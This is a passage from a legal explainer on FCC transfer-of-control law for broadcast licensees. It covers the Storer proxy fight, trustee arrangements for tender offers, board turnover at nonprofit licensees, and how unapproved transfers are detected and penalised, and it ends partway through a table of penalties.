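The Mass Media Bureau, the FCC's staff office for broadcasting, sided with the Committee on 29 March. It reasoned that executives get their authority from the board and the board from the shareholders, so the shareholders had ultimate control whoever the directors were, and there was no transfer to approve. The Bureau granted the short-form application anyway, "to remove any uncertainty" about whether the Committee could go ahead.

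Storer took the matter to the five commissioners, who decided it in an order of 22 April. They reversed the Bureau on one point, finding that electing the new board would transfer control, because de facto control counts. But they also found that the change would not be substantial, so the Committee did not need the long form.

| Commissioner | Would the election transfer control? | Did the Committee need the long form? |
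|---|---|---|
| Fowler (chairman) | No | No |
| Dawson | No | No |
| Patrick | Yes | No |
| Rivera | Yes | Yes, but the review could follow the election |
| Quello | Yes | Yes, before the new directors took over |

Three commissioners found a transfer, and three rejected the long form. Patrick was the only one in both groups.

The D.C. Circuit heard Storer's appeal on 2 May and upheld the FCC the same day, five days before the shareholders' meeting. Nobody disputed on appeal that the election would transfer control, because Storer's case depended on that finding and the Committee had already won what it needed. The court therefore ruled only on whether the FCC could treat the transfer as insubstantial. The idea that a new board can amount to a transfer of control rests on the FCC's order rather than the court's ruling.

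### Three questions about the nominees

The commissioners added questions to the ordinary short form because the Committee proposed to put in people whom the FCC had never examined. For each proposed director, the Committee had to disclose:

- the nominee's citizenship;
- any adverse findings or consent decrees involving a felony, antitrust, unfair competition, fraud, unfair labour practices or discrimination;
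- any attributable interests in cable television systems, newspapers or other broadcast stations.

The FCC could use the answers to check whether the nominees were legally fit to direct a broadcaster, but it would learn little about how they meant to run Storer's stations until they found buyers. Storer and several public interest groups objected in particular that the FCC would not examine the nominees' commitment to equal employment opportunity. The FCC replied that Storer's employment programme was on file with its last renewal application, that the company would still be responsible for it, and that the Committee had promised not to change it. The court accepted this and added that the disclosures would show any nominee's record of discrimination. It also noted that Storer had raised no material question about any nominee's qualifications.

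### Why the FCC called the change insubstantial

The Commission's main reason was that the shareholders would give nothing up. The Committee was asking for their votes at one meeting and was not buying their shares or changing their voting rights. Ohio corporation law, which governed Storer, required shareholders to elect a board every year and let holders of 25 percent of the stock call a special meeting at any time to remove it. The new directors would need a two-thirds vote of the shareholders to liquidate the company, and then the FCC's approval on the long form to sell the stations. The shareholders could elect the Committee's nominees in May, reject the liquidation plan in July and put the old board back.

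The FCC also compared the election to a case on its short-form list, in which a licence moves from a company to its subsidiary or to another company owned by the same shareholders. Ownership stays the same in both cases, but the comparison is only partly apt. The same people usually go on running the station when a licence moves to a subsidiary, whereas the Committee wanted to remove the people in charge.

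Timing also mattered, because dissident shareholders often start a proxy contest only weeks before a meeting, for tactical reasons. If the directors' lawyer could force a long-form review, the delay could last past the meeting. The court thought this might protect incumbents from challenge, contrary to both the federal securities laws on shareholder democracy and the purpose of section 309. The FCC acknowledged that it would have to require the long form, whatever the delay, if the statute demanded it, so convenience alone could not have justified the short form.

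Storer argued that working control is still control, so losing it must be a substantial change. The court answered that working control comes in degrees. A board or executive whose position rests on a large block of votes has more control than one who serves "solely by the grace of others". Kluge's position at Metromedia rested on his 26 percent, while at Storer, as far as the Commission could tell, a majority of the shareholders could withdraw the directors' authority at the next meeting.

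Much of this reasoning depends on Storer's rules. In a company that elects a third of its directors each year and lets nobody call a special meeting, shareholders who regretted their choice might need two years to reverse it. The FCC limited its decision to the circumstances of the case, so an applicant with such rules could not assume the same treatment.

### Who controls the proxies

Quello (1985), in *Statement of FCC Commissioner James H. Quello*, argued that shareholder control of Storer was a "fiction". He called Storer a classic widely held corporation, in which control belongs to whoever runs the company's requests for proxies. Before each annual meeting, management draws up a list of candidates and asks shareholders to sign over their votes. Shareholders who receive only one list can either support it or not respond, so in practice management picks the board that is supposed to supervise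 it.

His evidence came from Storer's own record. Over the previous three years management's candidates had won almost unanimously, and shareholders had overwhelmingly approved every management proposal. Institutional investors held most of the stock but took no active part in decisions. Management's own holding was similar in size to the Committee's 5.3 percent, so a stake that small did not rule out control. If the Committee won, it would take over the proxy machinery along with the board seats, and shareholders would go back to approving whatever list of candidates they were sent.

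This theory conflicted with what Storer's lawyer had told the FCC in 1976, that de facto control had passed to the general public. Quello answered that a company's earlier statement could not override the facts. Storer had also failed to identify the members of its controlling group, but Quello thought the FCC needed to know only that the group would lose control. He conceded that the FCC might need exact names if someone wanted to take the company private, which was Kluge's situation.

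The voting record is weaker evidence than Quello made it out to be. Shareholders may vote almost unanimously for management because they have no real say or because they are satisfied. A contested election shows which explanation is right, because shareholders can then choose a second list of candidates. A management that could lose such an election to a group with 5.3 percent of the stock held control only as long as most shareholders let it.

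Quello had a stronger argument about the size of the change. Everyone with operating authority could be replaced by people the FCC had never reviewed, who planned to dissolve the company. Because the statute says "ownership or control", he thought the majority had to explain why a complete change in control did not count without some change in ownership. The court answered that a change in votes is a major factor but not a strict requirement, which leaves it unclear what other facts would have been enough.

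He also disputed that the full procedure would have frustrated the shareholders. The Committee itself said that dissidents announce proxy fights up to eight weeks before a meeting, and he thought the FCC could finish an expedited long-form review in about that time. The Committee had chosen when to file and had allowed seven weeks. If the 30-day wait was still too burdensome, the shareholders could vote on schedule and the winners could take their seats after approval, as a group called the Media Access Project had proposed.

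That last proposal deals with delay better than the majority's reasoning suggests, because incumbents could no longer use the FCC to postpone the vote. The drawback is that the losing board would go on running the company for weeks or months between the election and the approval, and could sign contracts or sell assets against its successors' wishes.

### Officers, managers and gradual changes on the board

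A company does not need the FCC's approval to replace its officers or station managers. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that these people may have substantial working control from day to day, but treated their replacement as the company's own business. A board can therefore replace its chief executive with an outsider without filing an application, and the same board supervises the new chief executive.

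This freedom covers employees who answer to the licensee. A chief executive who also owns a controlling block of shares keeps that block after losing the job, and selling it is a separate event. If the company hires an outside firm to run its operations, the FCC can ask whether the firm has taken control, as it did with the managers in La Star and Atlantic City.

Directors may also change without approval, provided they change gradually. The court gave the example of several directors retiring or resigning over a year. At the time of its Storer decision, the FCC required the company only to record such changes in its annual ownership report. Quello described this practice as a kind of presumption that no transfer had occurred. He thought the Committee's plan to replace the board at a single meeting rebutted that presumption.

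Suppose three of the original directors on a nine-member board retire each year. After three years none of the nine is left, and the FCC has learned of the changes from the annual reports. If the same nine people had lost their seats in one contested election, the winners would have needed the FCC's consent. Treating the two cases differently makes sense when the remaining directors choose each newcomer, because the newcomers join a majority whose policies they have to work with. It makes less sense if one outside group supplies all three newcomers every year.

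Neither the court nor Quello said how many directors would have to be replaced, or how quickly, for gradual change to count as a transfer. An outside group that replaced directors slowly to avoid review would still face the factual test of control, under which the FCC could examine whether the new directors were acting together. But the FCC might not notice such a group, because the list of directors in an annual report does not show who recruited them.

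The FCC had once before considered a new board after it had taken office. In a 1973 case involving TelePrompter, a cable television company, it consented to the newly elected board because the members had submitted their qualifications and were qualified.

### A trustee for Multimedia

Storer's shareholders kept their shares, but in the next contest, over Multimedia, the bidder wanted to buy shares. Cooke, acting through One Two Corporation, made a tender offer, a public offer to buy shares directly from the shareholders at a stated price. The offer would give him a majority of the votes, so he needed the long form. A few days can decide a takeover contest, and a long review gives a rival or the existing management time to arrange another deal.

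The Commission's solution, adopted on 12 July 1985, put a trustee, Eugene McCarthy, between the shareholders and the bidder.

1. The FCC approves the trustee quickly, without the 30-day wait or petitions to deny.
2. The trustee acquires the shares that shareholders have tendered, which gives him legal ownership of a majority.
3. He holds them while the FCC reviews the bidder's long-form application. Multimedia's existing directors and officers go on running the stations, and he stays out of the way unless they act in a manner that endangers the company's assets.
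4. If the FCC approves the bidder, the trustee hands over the shares. If it refuses, he sells them to someone else.

The shareholders get their money without waiting for the FCC, and the bidder does not take over until the agency has examined the bidder. The difficulty was finding a legal basis for approving the trustee quickly, since the trustee would own most of the company.

The majority said the change was insubstantial because the restrictions on the trustee left control with the remaining shareholders and the incumbent management. It also relied on section 309(f), which lets the FCC grant a temporary authorisation, for renewable periods of up to 180 days, in "extraordinary circumstances requiring temporary operations in the public interest". The FCC must also find that delay would seriously prejudice the public interest. Agency lawyers call this authorisation a special temporary authority.

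Quello (1985) rejected both in *Dissenting statement*. He objected to the shareholders' loss of voting rights and argued that the trustee might not be able to stay out of the business, since some of a broadcaster's assets are inseparable from its operations. If the directors let a popular presenter's contract lapse, the trustee might have to intervene to protect the value of the shares. The trustee would then control the stations, although the FCC had never formally considered whether he was qualified to.

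Quello argued that the FCC had used section 309(f) to keep stations on the air or to start new services in unusual conditions. The subsection originally covered only "emergency operations". Multimedia's stations were broadcasting normally, and Quello noted in another statement that the bidder did not intend to change what the stations did. A purchase of shares was therefore hard to describe as a temporary operation that the public needed.

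He was also right that the effects of the purchase were not temporary. A trustee who had to get the best price would sell the shares as a block rather than scatter them among thousands of small investors again, because a block that carries control is worth more. Even if the FCC refused the bidder, Multimedia would pass from its public shareholders to some new controlling owner. In a 1973 case involving Pacific Power and Light, the FCC had let a trustee hold two large blocks of stock because that transfer could be undone.

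Quello's last objection was that, during the review, the company would have directors whom most of the shareholders had in effect voted against by selling, and a majority owner ordered not to interfere. The FCC had not said who would settle a dispute between them. If the bidder's application went to a hearing, this arrangement could last as long as a full television licence term.

### Ninety days instead of a trustee

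His alternative was a faster long form, in which the FCC would promise to approve the bidder's application or send it to a hearing within 90 days of filing. To meet the deadline, it would probably accept only formal pleadings, limit their length and refuse amendments while the application was pending. The FCC would then decide whether the buyer was qualified before anyone bought a majority of the shares.

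This follows the statute more closely than using a trustee does, and it preserves the public's right to petition beforehand. But it would help a hostile bidder much less. Ninety days is a long time to keep an offer open, and the directors could spend it looking for a friendlier buyer. The FCC could also meet its deadline on a difficult application by ordering a hearing, which might take years. Quello answered that only Congress could adjust the Communications Act to suit shareholders.

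The majority used the trustee device again within weeks, when L. P. Media made a tender offer for the Evening News Association, with G. William Miller as trustee. The majority had earlier treated Multimedia's upcoming shareholders' meeting as the extraordinary circumstance that justified haste. Quello pointed out in his *Dissenting Statement* of 26 August that the Evening News Association had no such meeting coming up.

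Opponents in that case also warned that some officers and directors might leave once a hostile buyer had the majority. The Commission replied that "those who remain behind will continue to operate the stations" and would hire replacements. That would ordinarily be a good answer, because companies may replace officers freely. But the Commission's majority had relied on the existing management to show that control was not moving, so many departures would weaken its argument. Quello thought the FCC should at least have considered the disruption.

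### The 1986 policy statement

The FCC had little experience with hostile bids before these cases. According to the Associated Press' *FCC Seeks Legal Advice on Broadcast Takeover Policy*, the only earlier attempt to seize a publicly held broadcast property from its management was American Express's 1979 offer for McGraw-Hill, which owned four television stations. American Express withdrew before the FCC acted. In July 1985 the agency asked corporate lawyers, the American Bar Association and the public for advice, including on whether the stockholders, the directors or the managers really control a publicly owned corporation.

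The staff wanted a policy that complied with the Communications Act, stayed neutral between the bidder and the incumbents, respected state corporate law and worked quickly. They suggested a trustee, noting that two federal transport regulators had used trustees in roughly similar cases. Quello, a former broadcaster, objected at once. On 8 July the commissioners adopted the notice asking for comments. Four days later, before the public could advise them on using trustees, they approved one for Multimedia.

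The FCC adopted its Policy Statement on Tender Offers and Proxy Contests on 30 January 1986. It said it would typically use the expedited procedure from Storer for proxy contests that would not bring a substantial change in control. For tender offers, it would grant special temporary authority to a qualified, independent trustee, who could complete the purchase and hold the shares during the long-form review. The trustee could vote the shares and oversee the company, subject to limits. The FCC reserved the right to take a different approach in a particular case, and later in 1986 it refused a temporary authorisation to the bidder MacFadden Acquisition.

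A bidder could weaken this safeguard by buying shares in stages. Bork (1987), in *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. Federal Communications Commission*, observed that the trustee would apparently hold only the last of a series of separate purchases. If a bidder bought 45 of the 100 shares in Ms Adams's company on the stock market over a year and then made an offer for six more, the trustee would hold the six and the bidder would vote the 45. The FCC could still find that the 45 percent had already given the bidder actual control, but it would have to investigate first.

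### Neither side gets a ruling

The United Church of Christ's communications office and other groups that represented viewers and listeners asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the statement. They argued that tender offers are too common to be "extraordinary" and have nothing to do with a station's operations. They also objected that the trustee would deprive them of evidence, because in a transfer case the FCC may consider only the present licensee and the proposed one. After the quick approval the trustee would be the present licensee, so viewers could no longer argue that the old management had served them well and the bidder would do worse, or that the old management had served them so badly that it had no right to a licence to sell.

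In August 1987 the court dismissed the challenge as unripe, which means too early to decide. Judge Bork, writing for the majority, reasoned that the FCC had not bound itself to use a trustee in every case, as MacFadden showed. Tender offers might not all count as extraordinary circumstances. FCC counsel had also suggested at oral argument that the agency might no longer let opponents cite the old management's good service in any transfer case, with or without a trustee. If so, the use of a trustee would not be what deprived the groups of that argument. The majority dismissed the challenge to the policy on proxy contests for similar reasons.

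The FCC itself had asked for a decision because it wanted to know whether its policy was lawful. Chief Judge Wald would have given one, because she thought a judge could decide whether section 309(f) was limited to events like hurricanes without the details of a particular bid. She warned that a court reviewing a live takeover would have to rush, and that the bid might be over before the court could rule. Bork answered that the court regularly handled urgent appeals and could still decide a recurring question after a bid had ended.

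Wald seems to have been right. Nine years later Sewell (1996), in *Hostile Tender Offers For Companies Holding Licenses*, described the FCC's authority for the procedure as still in dispute, though he concluded that it had a basis in the statute and that bidders needed something like it. The policy formally remained in place, and at the end of April 2025 the Code of Federal Regulations still referred readers to it under *Tender offer and proxy statements* (1986).

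### Storer after the end of Chevron deference

The Storer court found the statute and its history inconclusive on the meaning of "substantial change," so it applied the rule from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a Supreme Court decision from the year before. That rule required judges to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court abandoned the rule and told judges to find the best reading themselves. It also said that it was not reopening earlier cases decided under Chevron, so their holdings that particular agency actions were lawful keep their ordinary force as precedent.

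Storer therefore remains good authority in the D.C. Circuit, but only for the narrow point that the FCC could lawfully treat that election as an insubstantial change. Someone who wants to replace the board of a company that has annual elections, scattered shareholders and similar rights to remove directors can still rely on it. It offers less protection when the facts differ. If the FCC used the modified short form where shareholders could not easily remove the new board, a court would have to consider for itself whether Congress meant to exempt such a change, and Quello's argument about the words "ownership or control" would get a fuller hearing than it got in 1985.

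The FCC could reply without relying on Chevron. Section 309(g) expressly allows it to adopt "reasonable classifications of applications", and in Loper Bright the Supreme Court accepted that Congress may give an agency such discretion. The Storer court cited the same provision. But Congress tied this power to the purposes of section 309, which include letting the public object to substantial changes, so the FCC could not classify an obviously substantial change as minor.

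The trustee procedure is more open to legal challenge because the D.C. Circuit never ruled on whether it was lawful. A bidder using it now would need a court to agree that buying a majority of a healthy company's shares counts as a temporary operation in extraordinary circumstances, and the court would not have to defer to the FCC's reading of those words.

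## Board turnover in nonprofit licensees

The FCC let Storer's shareholders elect a new board on a modified short form largely because they kept their shares and could vote the old directors back in. That reasoning is hard to apply to nonprofits such as community radio groups, religious broadcasters and state universities, because they have no shareholders. In some, the members elect the directors, and in others the sitting directors choose their successors. Either way, the directors decide what the station does and are the nearest thing the organisation has to owners.

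Boards also change more often than owners do. Nonprofit directors are generally volunteers, and many serve fixed terms. Within a few years, most of the people the FCC approved may have left without anyone trying to take over the station. The FCC has never adopted a rule on when such turnover counts as a transfer of control, a question that also matters for AI developers controlled by a nonprofit board.

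### Counting directors as owners

In *The FCC's Transfer of Control Process for Noncommercial Stations*, a law firm's note to clients, Andrews writes that the FCC treats each member of a nonprofit's governing board as having an ownership interest in its stations. A director on a seven-member board therefore holds 14.3 percent. The licensee lists its directors in an ownership report every two years.

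The Broadcast Law Blog, a site on broadcast regulation, describes an applicant for a noncommercial FM station that tried to depart from this approach. It told the FCC that one person, the head of a monastery, controlled it. A competing applicant searched the state's records and found six directors, two of whom were not US citizens. The first applicant replied that all six belonged to the same religious order and that the others could not challenge their superior. The FCC rejected this because state law gave the board the power to govern the organisation. Adding the other five directors to the application would have been a major change of control, so the FCC dismissed the application.

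In La Star the FCC looked past the formal arrangements, but here it seems to have relied on them. Legal control and actual control both count, though, and the monastery's application had left out most of the people with legal control. The law let the other five directors outvote their superior, whatever the order's own rules were.

Andrews puts the threshold at turnover of 50 percent or more. The count starts from the last board the FCC approved through an application it could grant or refuse, such as one for a new licence or an assignment. Ownership reports do not restart the count, because the FCC does not approve the boards listed in them. A licensee can therefore report every new director on time and still cross the threshold without the FCC's consent.

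### The 1989 inquiry

In 1989 the FCC issued a notice of inquiry, a request for comments that can come before a proposed rule, on transfers of control at licensees without stock. According to Wiley Rein's *Weighing in on a Debate* (2023), a law firm alert, the FCC tentatively concluded that gradual changes in the board of a membership organisation are not a transfer of control, as long as a majority of the directors are not replaced at one time.

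In *NCE October 2007 Window MX Group 543* (2016), a decision on an application by the KBOO Foundation, the FCC quoted a different part of the notice, where the 1989 commissioners thought that replacing a majority of a board in less than a year "would effectively break continuity in the board". The two tests can give different answers, since five of nine directors can leave one by one within a year.

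Readers of the notice also disagree about which form a sudden change needs. A 2016 post on the Broadcast Law Blog says the notice suggested the long form for sudden changes and the short form for gradual ones, which it treated much like an owner moving her licence into her own corporation. KBOO argued that under the notice even a sudden change was an insubstantial transfer. The FCC rejected KBOO's argument because the notice was not binding, and did not say whether KBOO had read it correctly.

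KBOO's reading would fit a membership organisation fairly well, because the members, like Storer's shareholders, can vote out a new board they regret. An organisation with a self-perpetuating board has no such members, so if a new group takes over the board, nobody outside it can reverse the change by voting.

The FCC never turned the notice into rules. In 2014 its staff wrote that "we have not formally adopted standards" on which changes at these licensees need the long form, and by early 2016 the agency had closed the proceeding.

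The FCC did settle one part of the question for low-power FM, whose rules prohibited the transfer of station permits and licences. Colorado Christian University had asked the agency to reconsider those rules, and the FCC replied that gradual turnover, even if it left a board with a majority of new members, "will not, by itself, constitute a prohibited transfer of control". Otherwise a small station could have broken the rules just by replacing board members as they left. The FCC described this as consistent with its practice for full-power noncommercial stations.

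### One year as the dividing line

Without a rule, lawyers based their advice on the notice and on what the staff accepted. Andrews describes the practice for boards on which half or more of the members have changed.

| Speed of the change | Private nonprofit | Governmental licensee, such as a state university |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual: over more than a year, through the licensee's normal procedures | Short form | Ownership reports only |
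| Sudden: within a year | Long form | Short form |

The one-year line probably comes from the sentence the FCC quoted in the KBOO decision. A licensee that has to file the long form because of that line faces a much longer process, since opponents can petition against the long form, while staff usually handle the short form within days. The lighter treatment of governmental licensees makes sense because a city or state still controls its station no matter how many trustees it replaces.

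Other lawyers thought that gradual board turnover required no application. According to the Broadcast Law Blog, they argued that nobody thinks a state university has come under new control because most of its trustees changed over five years, and that a public company doesn't ask for approval when almost all its shareholders have changed over ten years. The second analogy is weaker because scattered shareholders leave the running of the company to others, whereas a nonprofit's directors run it themselves.

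### KBOO and La Casa Dominicana

The FCC had firmer rules for nonprofits that were still waiting for a licence. It accepted applications for new noncommercial stations only during short filing windows, and applicants could not make major changes outside those windows. Under the rule in force in 2016, a change was major if the original parties kept 50 percent or less of the ownership. The FCC applied this to nonprofits by counting board seats.

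KBOO applied in October 2007 for a station in Chehalis, Washington. By November 2008, more than half its board had been replaced within less than a year, and in January 2011 it reported another majority change, over about a year. It asked the FCC to waive the rule on such changes, as the agency had done for older applicants whose boards had undergone "routine and inevitable changes" during a decade of delay. FCC staff agreed, reasoning that KBOO had followed its bylaws and had never replaced half the board at one time.

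The commissioners reversed the staff in 2016 and dismissed the application, more than eight years after KBOO filed it. They held that KBOO had shown no special circumstances and that following the bylaws did not prove continuity in the organisation. Commissioner Ajit Pai accepted the result but objected to the rule. He would have dismissed such an application only on evidence of a break in continuity, such as a hostile takeover or a dramatic change of mission.

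Two months later the commissioners decided a case that did involve a dispute. The FCC's *La Casa Dominicana de Hazleton, Inc* (2016) concerned a Pennsylvania group that had a seven-member board when it applied for a low-power FM station. In August 2014 the group told the FCC that it had removed three directors and added three new ones. Four of the original seven, or 57 percent, remained, so this change alone was within the limit. In September the group voted to enlarge the board.

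La Casa did not amend its application to show any of this, and in November 2014 the FCC granted a construction permit, believing that the board was unchanged. The three expelled directors and one other original member then wrote to the FCC as "the majority of the board", which they were according to the list on file, and asked it to rescind the permit. The staff treated the permit as surrendered. When La Casa showed that the three had already lost their seats, the staff reopened the application so that La Casa could correct its list of directors.

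The new list had 14 names, only three of them from the original application. The staff dismissed the application because the original directors held only 21 percent of the votes, and the commissioners agreed. They described the change as "a sudden addition of new members", allegedly the result of a conflict within the organisation. Enlarging the board to 14 would have broken the rule even if all seven original directors had stayed, because they would have held exactly half the votes and the rule required more than half.

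Pai (2016), in *Statement of Commissioner Ajit Pai*, repeated that routine turnover should not be grounds for dismissing an application and that the FCC should not "micromanage the day-to-day governance of nonprofit organizations". But he thought dismissal was right after "a battle for control of the organization". His test and the FCC's rule led to the same result for La Casa, but they might have led to different results for KBOO, because there was no sign that anyone had tried to take it over.

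In 2019, under Chairman Pai, the FCC proposed to reclassify gradual board changes as minor. The FCC (2020) adopted several of its 2019 proposals in final rules published in the Federal Register in February 2020, so an applicant whose board has changed should check the current rule before relying on either 2016 decision.

Both decisions interpret rules about amending an application, so they don't establish when a nonprofit that already has a licence needs consent. The consequences also differ. An applicant with a new majority could lose its place, while a licensee with one can usually apply for approval.

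### A staff ruling that gradual change needs no consent

In August 2023, FCC staff dealt with an existing licensee, Northwest Rock N Roll Preservation Society. The Washington State nonprofit ran a translator, a small transmitter that rebroadcasts another station's signal. Since applying for the translator permit, it had added and replaced board members several times without ever asking for the FCC's approval.

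Two commercial broadcasters, Bustos Media and Bicoastal Media, raised the issue when they opposed an application by the society, according to Radio World's *Licensee Faces $20K Fine for Misuse of FM Translator*. Bustos had its own reasons to look for faults, since the society had objected to a translator Bustos wanted to build. That dispute continued in the FCC's *Bustos Media Holdings, LLC* (2023).

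The staff rejected the claim of an unapproved transfer. They said that the 1989 notice did not bind them but was appropriate to follow in this case. Because its board had changed gradually, the society had not needed consent, even though the board was no longer the one the FCC had approved. The staff proposed a $20,000 fine for other violations, but the FCC later dropped the fine because of the financial burden, as Radio World reported.

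Noncommercial stations can cite the ruling, but the commissioners could take a different view. The staff did not say how slowly a board must change for the change to count as gradual.

### Family Stations applies anyway

Some licensees still ask for consent. Family Stations, a nonprofit that holds licences for several noncommercial stations, requested approval for changes that had "occurred gradually over time" since the FCC last approved a transfer of control, in June 2021. An exhibit to its application, *Pro Forma Transfer of Control*, lists the board as it stood on 1 October 2023, about five weeks after the staff's ruling on the society.

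| Date | Directors | Of whom approved in June 2021 | Their share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| February 2022 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| June 2022 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| November 2022 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| August 2023 | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The filing mentions no dispute, and a pro forma application seems reasonable. Still, the choice of form depends heavily on how turnover is counted. Half of the approved directors had left by February 2022, within about eight months, which could point to the long form under the one-year line. But the two who remained still had two-thirds of the votes, and their share did not fall below half until November 2022, about 17 months after the approval.

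Family Stations also applied after the changes had happened, although section 310(d) requires consent beforehand. A buyer of shares knows which purchase will give them a majority and can apply before making it, but a nonprofit may end up with a mostly new board because a director falls ill or, as at Family Stations, because it fills an extra seat.

### Nine seats at two speeds

Suppose a nonprofit licensee has nine directors, all of whom the FCC approved when it granted the licence. Each has one vote, so five make a majority.

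In one version, one of the nine directors retires every four months and the remaining eight choose a successor. The approved directors keep their majority until the fifth replacement, 16 months after the first, which leaves four of them. The ninth replacement, 32 months after the first, leaves none. Under the 2023 staff ruling the nonprofit probably does not need consent at any point, but a cautious lawyer would file the short form around the fifth replacement.

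If a director retires every two months instead, the fifth replacement comes eight months after the first. The nonprofit still replaces only one director at a time, so control has not been transferred according to Wiley Rein's summary of the 1989 notice. But under the one-year cutoff it needs the long form, even if the same five people join in the same order.

In another version, the members meet one evening and replace five of the nine directors. The new directors have an immediate majority and could dismiss the station manager and drop the news programme that night. Almost every lawyer thinks this kind of takeover needs the FCC's approval, and the usual advice is to apply on the long form. To comply with section 310(d), the five new directors should wait for the FCC's consent before taking their seats.

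### Slow changes with one person behind them

The FCC's distinction between gradual and sudden board turnover works when the speed of turnover is a good sign of whether an organisation has changed direction, as it was at La Casa. The dates of board changes are also easy to check.

A group can avoid the long form by taking over a board gradually. Suppose a donor who pays a third of the station's budget asks to nominate someone whenever a director retires, and the board agrees each time because it needs the money. At one seat every four months, the donor's nominees have a majority after 16 months and can then fill the other seats. The nonprofit has followed its bylaws throughout, and the FCC receives either a short form or no application. But if five tired volunteer directors retire on the same evening, after finding successors who share their views, the usual advice is to file the long form.

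The FCC has sometimes looked at motive as well as speed. In 2005 it waived the rule for a low-power applicant whose board had changed over four years, explaining that the changes had not grown out of "any party's desire to gain control over a pending radio station application". The donor's campaign would fail that test. The words "by itself" in the low-power FM order also let the FCC find a transfer when it has evidence beyond turnover, such as proof that the new directors took instructions from the donor.

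That evidence is hard to get. The expelled directors at La Casa wrote to the FCC because they had lost a fight, but directors who retire willingly have little reason to complain. Competitors found the monastery's undisclosed directors and challenged the society's board because they had applications or interests of their own at stake.

The FCC may not have a full list of directors to compare with the new one. Its 2023 settlement with a licensee called CSN concerned applications that had not named all the members of CSN's governing board.

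## How unapproved transfers are found and punished

The FCC licenses tens of thousands of radio and television stations, and the people who own and run them decide for themselves whether a change needs an application. A father can give his station to his daughter, or a donor can fill a nonprofit's board, without the FCC knowing. In the *Hearing Designation Order* (2026) on three radio stations in El Paso, Texas, FCC staff quoted the D.C. Circuit's description of this system as "largely self-policing".

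A licensee that discovers it transferred control without approval can still apply. In a 2000 fact sheet, the FCC told such licensees to file the right application as soon as possible, ask for temporary authority while they wait, and explain why they had not applied earlier. It also warned that a deal does not become pro forma just because it has already happened. Licensees that come forward voluntarily may get a lighter penalty.

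### How breaches come to light

Many breaches surface when the licensee wants something else from the FCC. On 22 November 2024, Jerrel Jones transferred all the voting stock of Courier Communications, which runs the Milwaukee station WNOV, to his daughter, Mary Ellen Jones. According to the FCC's *In the Matter of Courier Communications Corporation* (2026), the company did not ask for consent until 10 December 2025. Twelve days later, it applied to sell the station to Civic Media. The planned sale probably prompted the late request, since the buyer needed a seller the FCC had approved.

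FCC staff sometimes find more unapproved transfers than the licensee reported. In November 2021 a licensee owned through the Huse family's trusts applied for consent to a transfer it had made in 2019, and FCC staff found two more unapproved transfers while processing the application. Staff reviewing applications from the radio group Max Media found an unapproved transfer that resulted from a series of ownership changes since 2009, according to Barrett Media's *Max Media To Pay $15,000 Penalty Under FCC Consent Decree*.

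The ownership reports due every two years should reveal a new owner sooner, but a licensee may not file them. One of the three owners of a Mississippi AM station bought out the other two in 2015 without approval. The station then failed to file several ownership reports, and falsely certified in its renewal application that it had complied with the reporting rules, according to the Vermont Association of Broadcasters' *This Week at the FCC* (2026). The questions on the renewal form are useful, but a licensee that has hidden a change for years may not answer them truthfully.

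Even an accurate report shows only the formal owner. The El Paso stations' reports for 2022 and 2023 named Luz Maria Rygaard, who held all the shares, as the owner. But FCC staff suspect that her cousin Lorena Toscano, a Mexican citizen, was already in control.

In 2023, Rygaard applied to sell Toscano the shares for $10,000, and the documents the cousins filed made the staff suspicious. The contract listed a debt of $2,451,565 from the stations' parent company to Toscano but did not explain it. When the staff asked questions, they learned that Pro Radio, owned by Toscano and her two sisters, programmed the stations and sold their advertising. Rygaard had been Pro Radio's paid chief financial officer for part of the time she owned the stations (Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor*, February 2026).

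The rules required the stations to put the programming agreement in their public files, but the cousins said it was unwritten. The contract under which Rygaard bought the shares had already mentioned a debt of about $2.5 million, and the FCC approved that purchase in March 2022. A contract on file helps expose an unapproved transfer only if someone reads it and asks who the creditor is.

Outsiders find other breaches. Rivals have the strongest reason to look for them, as Centennial did with NewComm and Bustos did with the Washington nonprofit. Listeners can send informal complaints or petition against a pending application, but a court may not hear their appeal, as the Metromedia objectors learned. Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2024) describes a case in which FCC staff relied partly on a published article as evidence that a station owner's daughters had taken control and changed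 the format.

In another case, Bridge News, which holds 83 television licences, named Vincent Bodiford as its sole owner in 11 applications in 2023, although Manoj Bhargava owned it through another company. In March 2024 Bhargava was buying an interest in the radio company Audacy, and Audacy's lawyers noticed that the filings did not match. Bridge News' *Petition for Reconsideration* (2026) attributes the filings to an inadvertent error and notes that the company filed corrective applications eight days after its lawyer learned of the error.

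All these methods depend on the transfer leaving a trace that somebody has a reason to follow. Nobody knows how many unapproved transfers the FCC never discovers, so the recorded cases cannot show how often licensees comply.

### From admonishment to revocation

The FCC's mildest sanction is an admonishment, a formal finding that the licensee broke the rules, without a fine. The next step is a fine, which the Communications Act calls a forfeiture. In 2000 the FCC gave the base fines under section 1.80 of its rules as $8,000 for each unapproved substantial transfer and $1,000 for each pro forma one. It can raise or lower these amounts to fit the case.

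Recent settlements suggest that the FCC still starts from the larger figure. Courier paid $8,000 for one transfer, and the family in the 2024 case paid $16,000 for two. The FCC can also propose far larger fines, as it did for Nexstar and Mission.

Many cases end in a consent decree. The licensee admits the facts, makes a payment and often adopts a plan to prevent further breaches. In return, the FCC closes its investigation. In Courier's decree, FCC staff also promised not to use the same facts to question the company's fitness to hold a licence unless there was new evidence.

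The FCC can also attach conditions to a licence, as it did with NewComm's amended contracts, and punish a licensee that breaks them. Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (January 2026) reported that a satellite communications company had agreed to pay $175,000 for breaching conditions that came out of a federal review known as Team Telecom, the first financial penalty of its kind.

The FCC can also renew a licence for a shorter term. The Mississippi station settled on 1 April 2026, then missed a 10 April deadline for posting a list of its programmes. The FCC decided to renew its licence for one year instead of the usual eight, according to the May issue of Pillsbury's *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (2026).

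The FCC's most severe penalty is revoking the licence. Section 312 of the Act allows this if the holder knowingly made false statements to the FCC, or if the FCC learns of facts that would have justified refusing the licence.

### What licensees have paid

Two of the three cases below are from 2026. The third, from RadioInsight's *FCC Report 9/8*, shows how an owner's death can transfer control without anyone intending it.

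| Licensee | Change without approval | Delay | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier, Milwaukee | A father transferred all the voting stock to his daughter | Just over a year before it applied | $8,000 |
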